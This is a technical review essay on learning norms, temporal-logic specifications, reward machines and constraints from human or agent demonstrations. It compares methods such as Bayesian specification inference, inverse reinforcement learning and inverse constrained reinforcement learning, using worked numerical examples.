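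In one test, a motion-capture system recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a table with up to eight pieces. In some layouts, they had to stack a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl in that order. When the learner assumed that the subtasks form separate chains, it found the true formula in every case. When it assumed that they form branching trees and was given the full set of demonstrations, it added a rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon. All but four of the demonstrations followed this order, although nobody had required it. The method tolerates a few exceptions, unlike the simplest methods, but it still infers a requirement from a common habit.

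Inference took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. In a simulation with five places to visit, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to accept examples of unacceptable behaviour as well. In air-combat exercises, the extended method's classifications of missions as successes or failures agreed well with an expert commander's.

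### Favouring rules that are hard to satisfy by accident

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, keep the comparison with random behaviour but drop the skipping. A trajectory either satisfies a rule or doesn't. Let p be the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy the rule, and r the probability that random actions would satisfy it. If p is at least r, the probability of the rule is proportional to exp(n · D), where

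D = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

They rule the formula out if p is below r, because they assume that a demonstrator does at least as well as chance. They derive the expression from the principle of maximum entropy, so they assume nothing about the demonstrator except how often it satisfies the formula.

Suppose there are five demonstrations. A rule that all five satisfy, and that random actions satisfy 30% of the time, gets a weight of (1/0.3)⁵, or about 410. A stricter rule that one demonstration breaks, and that random actions satisfy only 10% of the time, gets a weight of about 910. So the learner can prefer a strict rule that one demonstration breaks to an easier rule that all five satisfy. A rule that nobody can break has r = 1, so its weight is 1 however many demonstrations satisfy it.

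Computing r is the slowest step, but the learner can skip much of it by using implications between rules. If one rule implies another, it is at least as hard to satisfy by accident. So if the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule explains them at least as well, and the learner needn't compute r for the looser one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues order the candidates by implication and search them starting with the strictest.

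In their experiment, a robot in a grid world started with two rules, to reach a charging tile and to avoid lava. A human operator gave five demonstrations to convey a third, that the robot must dry off before charging if it has stepped in water. The learner found exactly this rule among 930 candidates in 95 seconds, and computed r for only 172 of them. These figures make the method look slightly more efficient than it is, because a separate program had already worked out which candidates imply which, though Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that this step is needed only once for a given set of propositions.

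They object that Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2017 method is slow even with only two states and two actions. This is true of SlimChance, where a run took three to six minutes. But their own score has the same weakness as the state-based one. No trajectory in SlimChance satisfies G good, so p is zero and the demonstrator's constant trying does not raise the score.

Preferring the strictest rule also risks overfitting if the learner can express any rule. The strictest rule that fits five demonstrations is "do exactly what one of these five did", which random actions would almost never satisfy. The learner in the experiment avoids this rule only because its small grammar can't express it. In effect, the choice of grammar determines how far the learner generalises.

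Later work changed the model of the demonstrator and widened the search. The 2017 model reweights whole trajectories, as though the demonstrator could choose random outcomes as well as its actions. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces it with a model in which the demonstrator chooses only its actions. A direct calculation would take time exponential in the length of an episode, but a compressed representation of the MDP makes it polynomial. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) extends the search to finite automata in general. The method needs only a black-box planner and a program that finds an automaton to fit labelled examples. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. say they still used only a small number of predefined propositions.

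### Continuous signals

LTL needs propositions that are true or false, but speed, distance and force are numbers. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds its formulas from thresholds and time intervals. For example, G[0,5] (speed ≤ 2) means that the speed stays at or below 2 for the first five seconds. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) describes STL's robustness measure, which is positive if a signal satisfies the formula and larger if it does so by a wider margin. In the example, robustness is 2 minus the top speed over that interval, so a top speed of 1.7 gives 0.3 and 2.5 gives −0.5.

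Violation cost measures how long an agent breaks a rule, while robustness measures how badly. A driver who stays slightly above the limit all day has a high violation cost and a robustness just below zero. Robustness also changes smoothly as the learner moves a threshold, so the learner can tune thresholds numerically instead of treating each value as a separate formula.

STL inference usually assumes that someone has labelled each signal as desired or undesired, and it can be slow. Shah and colleagues ran an existing STL learner on their simulated task, with both desired and undesired examples. When they limited it to three clauses, it finished in 33 minutes but found none of the required behaviour. With five clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours.

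*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns from good demonstrations alone, using a similar logic with learnable thresholds. It alternates between two steps. First, a genetic search looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the learner's own trajectories as possible violate. Then reinforcement learning trains a new policy to earn as much reward as it can without violating the formula. If this policy behaves in a way that the demonstrators avoided, the genetic search tries to rule out the new trajectories, and the cycle repeats.

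This replaces the random agent with one that shares the demonstrators' goals, which removes much of the confusion between norms and purposes, but the learner has to know the task's reward function. The genetic search also gives a fitness of zero to any formula that even one demonstration violates, so it handles careless demonstrators no better than the simplest methods do.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. Two were navigation tasks, each with a state described by ten numbers and 20 demonstrations. The others were wiping a surface (nine numbers) and inserting a peg into a shallow hole (22 numbers), with 100 demonstrations each. They don't report how often the method recovered the true formula, but they give one learned formula for each task. They generated 1,000 trajectories that satisfied each learned formula and counted how many broke the true rule. The violation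 rates were 1.3% and 18.5% for the navigation tasks, 0% for wiping and 11.2% for inserting the peg.

In the first navigation task, the true rule was to always avoid red regions and to avoid blue regions until reaching a green one. The learned formula had almost the same thresholds and differed in its logic only if the agent started in a green region. In the second task, the agent had to visit red, green and blue regions in that order, and the learned formula captured this rule less well.

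Learning a formula doesn't guarantee that a policy will follow it. When the researchers tilted the hole far more steeply than in the demonstrations, 63.3% of the simulated insertions broke the true rule, though usually by very little. The learned rule still transferred to a real robot arm, which inserted the peg into holes at three new angles after four hours of further training at each angle.

### Whether the limits of 2017 still hold

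The field has since improved on the nine hours needed for 77 states. The fastest learners query a teacher about particular trajectories, so they don't need the Bellman update. Kasenberg and Scheutz had themselves proposed that the learner ask for demonstrations in new situations.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) begins with ten trajectories that a teacher has labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the labels. It then picks two, looks for a trajectory that satisfies only one of them, and asks the teacher to label it. Either answer rules out at least one formula. If no such trajectory exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner discards one without asking.

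With a simulated teacher, the learner identified all 36 target formulas, from as many as 5.1 million candidates. Sixteen of the targets were in environments with 62 to 154 states, including a taxi simulation and small mazes with locked doors, and the learner needed an average of 2.5 further questions to identify these. The search took 8.8 seconds for the largest formulas, which had seven symbols.

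These are the strongest recovery results, but they depend on more than demonstrations. The teacher knows the rule and never makes a mistake, and the learner knows the size of the target formula to within one symbol. In an environment, "identified" means only that the formula agrees with the true one on every trajectory possible there. So if vacuuming is the only way to clean a room, the learner might not discover the duty to vacuum.

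Recovery is much worse when the recordings contain errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) starts with labelled trajectories in which a faulty sensor may have changed some of the propositions. For each trajectory, the method considers every trajectory that differs from it in at most k places, and looks for a short formula that fits at least one from each group. In nine of the ten tests k was 1, so each recording contained at most one wrong value.

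The method did not recover the true formula in any of the ten tests. In four of them, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of these four, the method instead produced a rule that the air conditioning may run only when the room is occupied, which replaces an obligation to cool occupied rooms with a prohibition on cooling empty ones. Fahim and colleagues argue that their formulas are still closer to the truth than those of earlier methods, which seems right for some of the tests. Sensor errors may not be the only cause of the failures, because the researchers also let the formula misclassify up to a quarter of the trajectories to keep it short.

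Progress has been slower for demonstrations without labels. The 2026 survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* cites work from 2018 and 2022 as its examples of learning LTL formulas from demonstrations. Newer work addresses related problems. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), for instance, recovers reward machines, which are automata that determine an agent's rewards, without observing the rewards or the machine's states. But it assumes that the demonstrator's policy is optimal, which is a poor fit for people who sometimes break norms.

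World size is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2017, but formula length is still a serious one. Roy and Huang's largest target formulas have seven symbols and use three propositions. Scheutz and Little's supermarket has twelve norms. A single formula for all twelve would need 24 symbols by Roy and Huang's count, even if each norm were a plain ban on one thing.

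## Norm inference compared with reward inference

A learner could infer rewards instead of formulas, since long formulas are hard to find. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggested in 2016 that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could teach machines what people value. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that IRL isn't enough, because a reward that depends only on the current state can't express a norm that depends on what happened earlier, and because a system that has learned only rewards is hard to inspect and correct.

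### A guard without a memory

The proof uses an example with three states, which is equivalent to a guard patrolling two posts, A and B, with a corridor between them. The guard must alternate between the posts, so the right way to turn in the corridor depends on which post he just left, but the state records only that he is in the corridor.

In any MDP, an agent can earn the maximum reward by following a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. Whatever reward function IRL infers, the guard can therefore maximise it by always turning the same way. Such a guard breaks the norms more often than the 50% of the time that Arnold and colleagues calculate. If he starts at A and always turns towards B, he gets only his first turn right. A guard without a memory does best by tossing a coin at each turn, and he is then wrong half the time.

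### The care robot

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated care robot. The robot must give care if the person's last signal was consent, and must not if the last signal withdrew it. They write the norm as

G ((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)))

In words, whenever the person consents, the robot gives care at every step until the person withdraws consent. After any withdrawal, it gives none until the person consents again. The X is needed because careGiven records what the robot did at the previous step, so the robot's present action appears only in the next state.

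The state consists of the three propositions in the formula. Each of the two signals has a 10% chance of arriving at each step, and they never arrive together, so 80% of steps have no signal. On those steps, the right action depends on a signal that may have arrived many steps earlier.

In each of 500 trials, a planner that followed the formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and a standard IRL algorithm inferred a reward function and a policy from them. The policy then controlled the robot for another 30 runs of 30 steps each. In every trial, the policy chose the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps.

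A memoryless reward can work in this example after all, because careGiven records the robot's last action. The robot can follow a signal when there is one and otherwise repeat that action. Once the first signal has arrived, the robot obeys the norm perfectly using only the current state. A reward of one point for each action that fits this rule would teach the robot to follow it.

The IRL learner probably failed because it could attach rewards only to the six possible states, not to actions. The robot's action determines whether the next state includes care but does not affect the signals. With rewards on states alone, the same action is best in every state, so the robot either always gives care or never does. Either policy is wrong about half the time, which fits the results.

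Using the last action as a memory is fragile, though. If the robot withholds care by mistake once, it will keep withholding it until the next signal, which takes five steps on average to arrive, and the one-point reward would encourage this. A robot that remembered the signal itself could correct the mistake at the next step. The guard example has no such workaround, because nothing in the corridor shows where he came from.

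The test also covers only one side of the comparison, because Kasenberg and colleagues didn't run norm inference on the robot's behaviour. They say it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time. The norm's formula has 15 symbols, and their search had failed to return a true five-symbol rule in CleaningWorld.

### Adding the missing fact to the state

Adding the last signal to the state would fix this, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that neither the learner nor its designer knows in advance which facts about the past will matter. Knowing this, they write, is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". If the designer instead stores the whole history, the learner is never in the same state twice and can't apply what it learned on one occasion to the next. The remaining option is to work out what to remember while learning, and they point out that norm inference does this.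 The automaton built from a formula stores exactly the history that the norm requires.

The quoted phrase is too strong, because a designer could have the robot remember the last signal without knowing what the signals were for. The demonstrations would still have to show whether consent requires care, forbids it or makes no difference. The stronger point is that each yes-or-no fact held in general-purpose memory can double the number of states.

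Kasenberg and colleagues accept that norm inference needs someone to choose the propositions and that a suitable set may not be available in reality, but they note that IRL usually needs hand-chosen features too. Some IRL methods learn features from raw sensor data, and similar methods might find propositions, though these would perhaps be less interpretable.

This concession weakens their reply about memory, because whoever chose "consent given" and "consent withdrawn" as two of the robot's three propositions had already guessed most of what the norm is about.

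### Inferring norms from an agent that has none

The other half of the paper reverses the test by applying norm inference to demonstrations from an agent that only maximises reward. The world is a grid of 16 cells, and the agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time. In each of 50 trials, the researchers gave every cell a random reward and recorded 30 runs of 30 steps by the agent following the best policy. The norm learner had one proposition for each cell. It returned its Pareto-efficient formulas, and a planner then tried to satisfy each of them.

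In many cases the planner earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that norm inference is the safer choice, since it works for both kinds of demonstrator while IRL works for only one. They compare norm inference to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

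The test was probably easy, because when each cell has a fixed reward, the best policy is mostly to reach a good cell and stay near it, and a formula as short as "always be in this cell" leads to much the same behaviour. This is a good result if the learner only has to imitate, but if the aim is to identify a group's rules, every formula it returned was a false positive, because the agent had no norms.

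### Rewards with a memory

Kasenberg and colleagues directed their argument at standard IRL and acknowledged that it might not apply to a method that learns a reward and a memory together. Several methods now do this by learning reward machines. A reward machine has a finite set of nodes, moves between them according to the labels of each state, and outputs a reward that depends on its current node and those labels.

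The care robot's reward machine needs only two nodes, "consent" and "no consent", and a signal moves it from one to the other. In "consent" the machine gives a point for each step with care, and in "no consent" it gives a point for each step without it. The reward depends on the state and the node together, so a rule that assigns one action to each pair of state and node can obey the norm. The norm learner also pairs states with nodes when it combines a formula's automaton with the MDP. Automata can express some rules that LTL can't, such as "check on the patient at every second step, and at other times do as you like".

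So the claim about history is true of memoryless rewards but not of all rewards. Scheutz, who co-wrote both earlier papers, and Little now accept that learners can infer reward machines and that these can represent some history-dependent norms.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers reward machines from behaviour alone. It uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate how probable the demonstrations are under each candidate machine. It then searches for the most probable machine with simulated annealing, a random search that becomes less likely to accept worse candidates as it goes on. The prior favours machines that seldom give a reward and seldom change node.

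Topper and colleagues tested the method on three grid worlds. In each, an agent trained on the inferred machine earned at least as much reward as the demonstrator, which was deliberately imperfect. In a world with weak and strong coffee, the agent earned 2.0 per episode and the demonstrator earned 1.37. Another world, with lava, water and towels, had also been used by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who had five demonstrations and 930 candidates to search. Topper and colleagues used 1,000 demonstrations, but they had millions of candidates to search.

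Their learner was given the number of nodes and the possible rewards in advance. They also judged the machines by the reward earned, which doesn't show that the learner found the demonstrator's own machine. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the method has no guarantee of finding it.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) does provide a guarantee. Its method looks for pairs of histories after which the agent acts differently in the same state. For example, the guard turns towards B if he came from A and towards A if he came from B, so his reward machine must be in different nodes in the two cases. A solver then finds the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different nodes.

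If the world has S states and the true machine has at most u nodes, histories of up to S × u² steps are provably enough to find a machine that produces the same behaviour. For the guard, with three states and two nodes, the bound is 12 steps. The bound is often much larger than necessary. In a patrol task with 16 states and four nodes, it is 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough.

In one of their examples, which is close to a norm, a robot arm must stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden third. Once it has succeeded or broken the rule, it acts at random, so an observer can't tell from its later behaviour which happened. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted this behaviour. The smallest had three nodes, one fewer than the true machine, presumably because it merged "succeeded" with "broke the rule". Such a machine can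 still give a lower reward for breaking the rule, but it keeps no record of the violation. That record isn't needed to predict this robot's behaviour, but an agent that has to apologise or make amends would need it.

The guarantee requires exact knowledge of how the agent acts after each history. The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, extends the results to demonstrations and applies the method to data from experiments with mice.

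A later paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), removes the need for hand-chosen propositions by learning the state labels as well as the reward machine. In one example, a robot in a 16-cell warehouse repeatedly carried goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoided four dangerous cells. From the robot's behaviour after histories of up to nine steps, the method recovered the machine and correctly sorted the cells into pickup, drop-off, danger and everything else.

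This answers the objection about propositions better than either side did in 2018. But the learned labels have no names, so the method can find four cells that belong together, but a person has to work out that they are dangerous. The method also scales badly. In a patrol task of the same size, histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs for the solver to keep apart. When the learner could choose which histories to ask about, it needed fewer than 300,000 pairs and about an hour, half the time of the exhaustive method. Shehab and colleagues call the work a "foundational step" and not a complete practical solution.

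### Inspecting and correcting what was learned

The original contrast now rests mainly on the claim that explicit norms are easier to inspect and correct. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a shop where a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the customer, and a thief who gets caught loses the equivalent of $100. Buying the trinket gains the customer $30, while stealing it gains, on average, $60 minus $100 times the chance of getting caught. Stealing therefore pays better than buying if that chance is below 30%, and a learner that watches such customers will learn to steal.

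Arnold and colleagues admit that this is a problem for any method that learns morality by watching, including norm inference. But they argue that if the learner has an explicit list of norms, someone can tell it not to leave with unpaid goods, and it can add that ban to the list and maximise reward within it. If the learner has only rewards, someone has to find a penalty large enough to deter it from stealing. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $300 to make buying the better option.

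A learner can have this advantage and still use rewards. Arnold and colleagues recommend a hybrid in which norms limit how an agent may pursue reward. Cho and colleagues later built such a learner.

The claim about inspection has less support. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, none of which had tested this on people. They then asked 62 people whether every plan that satisfied a given specification would win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have been right about 50% of the time. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

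The task was harder than reading a formula, because participants had to work out everything the formula allowed. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people trained in LTL were fairly good at translating formulas into English. Their own study didn't test reward functions, which people may find even harder to check. But anyone who approves a learned norm before a robot acts on it has to work out what the norm allows, and this is easy to get wrong. For instance, the consent formula places no restriction on the robot before the first signal, so a robot that gives care to someone who has never consented doesn't violate it.

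## Inferring prohibitions from the gains that demonstrators pass up

A learner can infer norms as well as rewards. If it already knows what the demonstrator wants, it can look for norms in the gains the demonstrator passes up. Suppose a traveller wants to reach the next village by the shortest route but takes a long detour instead of an available shortcut. A ban on the shortcut would explain the detour. If she avoids a road that is longer than the one she takes, no ban is needed to explain her choice, because she already has a reason to avoid the longer road.

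Researchers call the rules they infer this way constraints, and most of them prohibit certain states or actions. They can also infer an obligation this way if neglecting it would save the demonstrator something, as when a diner leaves a tip instead of keeping the money.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gave an early version of this approach. The learner is given the demonstrators' objective and samples trajectories that meet it better than the demonstrated ones. The method assumes that the demonstrators would have used these trajectories if they could, so each must contain something forbidden. It then searches for a set of forbidden states such that every better trajectory passes through at least one of them and no demonstrated trajectory does. Many different sets usually fit, and the method has no principled way to identify the most probable one.

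### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing ranking. They assume a noisily rational demonstrator who chooses among whole trajectories. Without any constraint, the probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all possible trajectories. A constraint C rules some of them out. Their probability falls to zero, and the probabilities of the rest rise in proportion so that they still add up to 1. If p is the total probability of the trajectories that C rules out, then

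P(ξ | C) = P(ξ) / (1 − p) if ξ satisfies C, and 0 if it doesn't.

Each demonstration that satisfies C therefore multiplies the odds of C, compared with no constraint, by 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability that an unconstrained agent would have broken C. The demonstration is strong evidence for C when p is high and almost none when p is near zero.

Suppose the shortcut costs 4 and the detour 6, with β = 1. A traveller under no ban takes the detour with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 12%, and a traveller who obeys a ban takes it every time. Each detour therefore multiplies the learner's odds of a ban by about 8.4. If the learner starts with odds of 1 to 99, three independent detours raise the odds to about 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

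Suppose instead that the road the travellers avoid is two steps longer than the other. Without a ban they would avoid it 88% of the time, so each observation multiplies the odds of a ban by only 1.14. After three observations the learner puts the probability of a ban at about 1.5%, and it would need about 50 to reach 86%. So when nobody uses a supermarket aisle because it is two steps longer, this learner, unlike Scheutz and Little's, stays almost as uncertain as before about whether the aisle is banned.

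The conclusion is only as reliable as the learner's model of the traveller, including how much the traveller values each route. With β = 0.5, the same three detours would give a belief of 34%, and with β = 2, 99.9%. If the detour has a view that is worth 3 to the travellers, they would take it 73% of the time without a ban, so three detours should raise the learner's belief to only 2.5%. A learner that doesn't know about the view will still reach 86%.

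Different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, so most researchers assume that the learner knows the reward.

### Adding one ban at a time

By Scobee and Sastry's formula, the most likely constraint is the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out a demonstration. Taken literally, this is a ban on everything that nobody did. They avoid this by allowing only simple candidates, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature (such as walking on blue ground), and by adding them one at a time:

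1. For each candidate, the learner calculates the probability that an agent who obeys the bans found so far would break it at some point.
2. It discards any candidate that a demonstration violates.
3. It adds the candidate with the highest probability to its list of bans.
4. It repeats these steps until a further ban would barely improve the match between the predicted and the observed trajectories.

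This greedy procedure doesn't always find the best combination, but the bans it chooses rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

Stopping early also keeps the list of inferred prohibitions short. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstrator who walks around the middle of a grid. A ban on the middle row explains the extra steps. Bans on the top and bottom rows are also consistent with the path, but they explain little because the demonstrator had no reason to go there.

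However, the stopping rule ignores the number of demonstrations, which should matter. Scobee and Sastry measure the match by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and they choose it because it doesn't depend on that number. Suppose there is also a back lane to the village, which costs 8, and all three travellers took the detour. The learner correctly bans the shortcut first. It then expects 12% of travellers to use the lane, and banning the lane as well would improve the match by 0.127. That exceeds Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so the learner bans the lane too. This would be a good inference if 50 travellers had all taken the detour, but with three it is a poor one, because there was a 68% chance that none of them would use the lane even if it were allowed.

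In a test on a 9-by-9 grid, an agent had to get from one bottom corner to the other by a short path. With 100 demonstrations, the learner correctly found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and some forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the observed behaviour closely, but many of the bans it inferred were false.

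They also recorded 16 volunteers walking across a room around an obstacle. They first applied IRL to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, to learn what the walkers wanted. The learner then divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also banned three squares that were free. This two-stage design would suit norms well, because a learner that watched a community before it introduced a ban wouldn't have to guess what its members would have done without it.

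### Constraints as neural networks

The learner can check every candidate prohibition on a grid, but a robot whose state consists of a hundred numbers has too many to check. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) replace the list of candidates with a neural network ζ(s, a). Its output is close to 1 if action a is allowed in state s and close to 0 if it is forbidden. The field is now called ICRL, after the paper's title.

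Training alternates between two steps. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding what the network currently forbids. The network's parameters θ then move in the direction

average over demonstrations of ∇ log ζ(τ) − average over the agent's trajectories of ∇ log ζ(τ)

where ζ(τ) is the product of the network's outputs along trajectory τ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. This makes whatever the demonstrators do look more permissible and whatever the agent does look less so. If they behave alike, the two averages cancel. An additional term favours outputs near 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. Cho and colleagues' method, which learns formulas, has the same alternating structure.

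Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, a "half-cheetah" whose state has 18 numbers and an "ant" whose state has 113. Both earned reward for covering distance. Running backwards was easier than running forwards, so the researchers banned the region more than three units behind the start. The trained robots avoided that region and earned about as much as the demonstrators. An imitation method adapted to use the known reward did equally well.

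The methods differed when the researchers applied the constraints learned for the ant to other robots. An ant with two disabled legs and a simple point-shaped robot both performed as well as an expert when given ICRL's constraint. When given the constraints from the imitation method or an ordinary classifier, they never entered the banned region but did worse at their tasks than robots that ignored the ban, evidently because those constraints forbade far too much.

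This was a favourable test, because the ban covered exactly the region that an unconstrained robot would enter. The network also doesn't provide a readable rule. Kim and colleagues got closer to one by allowing only linear functions of the ant's speed as constraints, and their learner then recovered the true speed limit of 0.75.

The formula behind both Scobee and Sastry's method and the original ICRL is exact only when actions have predictable results. Liu and colleagues list several later methods for random outcomes. Two of these, like Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's method for formulas, model the demonstrator as choosing actions but not their results.

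### Bans, walls and lions

None of these methods can distinguish a norm from an obstacle. Anwar and colleagues illustrate theirs with an expert who takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is on the shorter one. Scobee and Sastry's example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. In each case the learner finds only that the demonstrator passed up a gain. This is enough for a robot that has to stay safe, but a learner that must learn the rules of the road needs other evidence, such as what happens to a driver who goes faster.

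The learned region can also be larger than the forbidden one. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods find the states from which a violation is unavoidable. For example, a car that is ten metres from a red light at 100 km/h hasn't broken any rule about red lights, but it can't stop in time. Careful drivers never get into that state, so the learner treats it as forbidden. If the learner then applies this constraint to a vehicle with much better brakes, it will forbid legal approaches.

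### Demonstrators who sometimes break the rule

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their model requires every demonstration to comply, so a single traveller on the shortcut reduces the probability of a ban to zero. The simplest remedy is to allow for disobedience, as Cranefield and colleagues do. Suppose that travellers ignore a ban 5% of the time and then choose as if it didn't exist. A detour still multiplies the odds of a ban by 8, while a shortcut divides them by about 20. After three detours and one shortcut, the learner's probability of a ban is 21%, and a fourth detour raises it to 68%.

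Many ICRL researchers instead change the constraint. A soft constraint gives each action in each state a cost c and limits the expected total:

E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ε

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* presents a method for learning constraints that demonstrators satisfy on average per episode, and tests it on simulated robots and real highway driving scenarios. If costs are non-negative and ε, the limit on average cost per episode, is 0, the constraint becomes hard and forbids anything that has a cost.

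A budget such as "don't speed for more than a minute per trip on average" permits some speeding, unlike a ban. Yet drivers who are a little careless about a ban may behave just like drivers who use up the budget. A learner that can only express budgets will therefore infer that the careless drivers were allowed to speed.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, use a penalty for each violation instead of a budget. They also let actions fail 10% of the time, so a demonstrator can break a rule by accident. In their grid worlds, demonstrators lost 50 points for each violation and 4 for an ordinary step, and gained 10 for reaching the goal, so they had little reason to break a rule on purpose. On hard constraints, they found that their method performed comparably to Scobee and Sastry's on measures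 that included false positives.

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth tested how much disobedience by demonstrators a learner can tolerate. They used half-cheetah demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained at least one violation. Even at 80%, agents trained with an existing ICRL method or with the researchers' own method hardly ever broke the rule. A third method earned no reward before its first violation. The result at 80% may be less impressive than it sounds, because one brief lapse was enough for a trajectory to count as violating, and the demonstrators may still have kept out of the banned region most of the time.

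### Watching several tasks

A learner that knows the demonstrators' goal can still infer too many prohibitions. Noisily rational demonstrators have some chance of going anywhere, so the learner can always fit the demonstrations a little better by forbidding places they never visited. Kim and colleagues address this by having the learner watch demonstrators pursue different goals under the same constraint.

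They tested the method on a simulated ant in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. There were ten tasks, and the learner was given each task's goal but not the locations of the walls. With demonstrations of only one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs didn't help. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

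The learner must be given the reward for every task, and the constraint must be the same in all of them. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) relaxes the first requirement with a method that must be given only the kind of reward the task has. The method learns an overall reward from the demonstrations, then splits it into a part for the task and a constraint that applies to any task.

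Even ten tasks are far too few to guarantee finding the true constraint. Kim and colleagues calculate that such a guarantee requires as many distinct demonstrators as there are pairs of states and actions, so a world with 100 states and four actions would need 400. The constraint must also prevent each demonstrator from earning more. The researchers consider this goal unrealistic and instead prove that, with enough tasks, a learner can perform well and safely on average in new tasks of the same kind. That guarantee is useful for a robot in a kitchen but less useful for norm inference, since a learner can behave well on average and still be wrong about the rule.

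Some recent work also aims more to produce safe behaviour than to identify the rule behind it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' method to help build a function that a controller can use to avoid unsafe states. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, try to avoid overcautious agents by scoring each action on both its expected reward and the safety of the states involved. Their agent will take some potentially unsafe steps if the reward is high enough. This may be sensible for a robot, but the method produces a policy rather than a list of prohibitions.

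### Whether a penalty would do as well

Hugessen and colleagues argue that most of this machinery is unnecessary. An ICRL learner has to find a cost function, a multiplier λ that determines how heavily the cost counts, and a policy that maximises reward minus λ times cost. But if the learner can scale the cost function freely, it doesn't need λ, because doubling the cost has the same effect as doubling the multiplier. The problem then becomes ordinary IRL, where the learner already knows part of the reward and has to find a penalty.

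They compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, with constraints that mostly banned certain positions. The basic IRL version broke the constraints less often than a standard ICRL method on most measures, and an improved version also earned more reward. They don't conclude that IRL is always better, partly because the two methods used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, and their results varied a lot between runs.

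The main reply is that a penalty may no longer deter the learner when circumstances change. Suppose the learner explains the detours by a penalty of 2.5 on the shortcut, which raises its cost from 4 to 6.5. If roadworks then raise the cost of the detour to 7, the learner will take the shortcut, whereas a learner that had inferred a ban would not. Liu and colleagues give an example of this kind, as does *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

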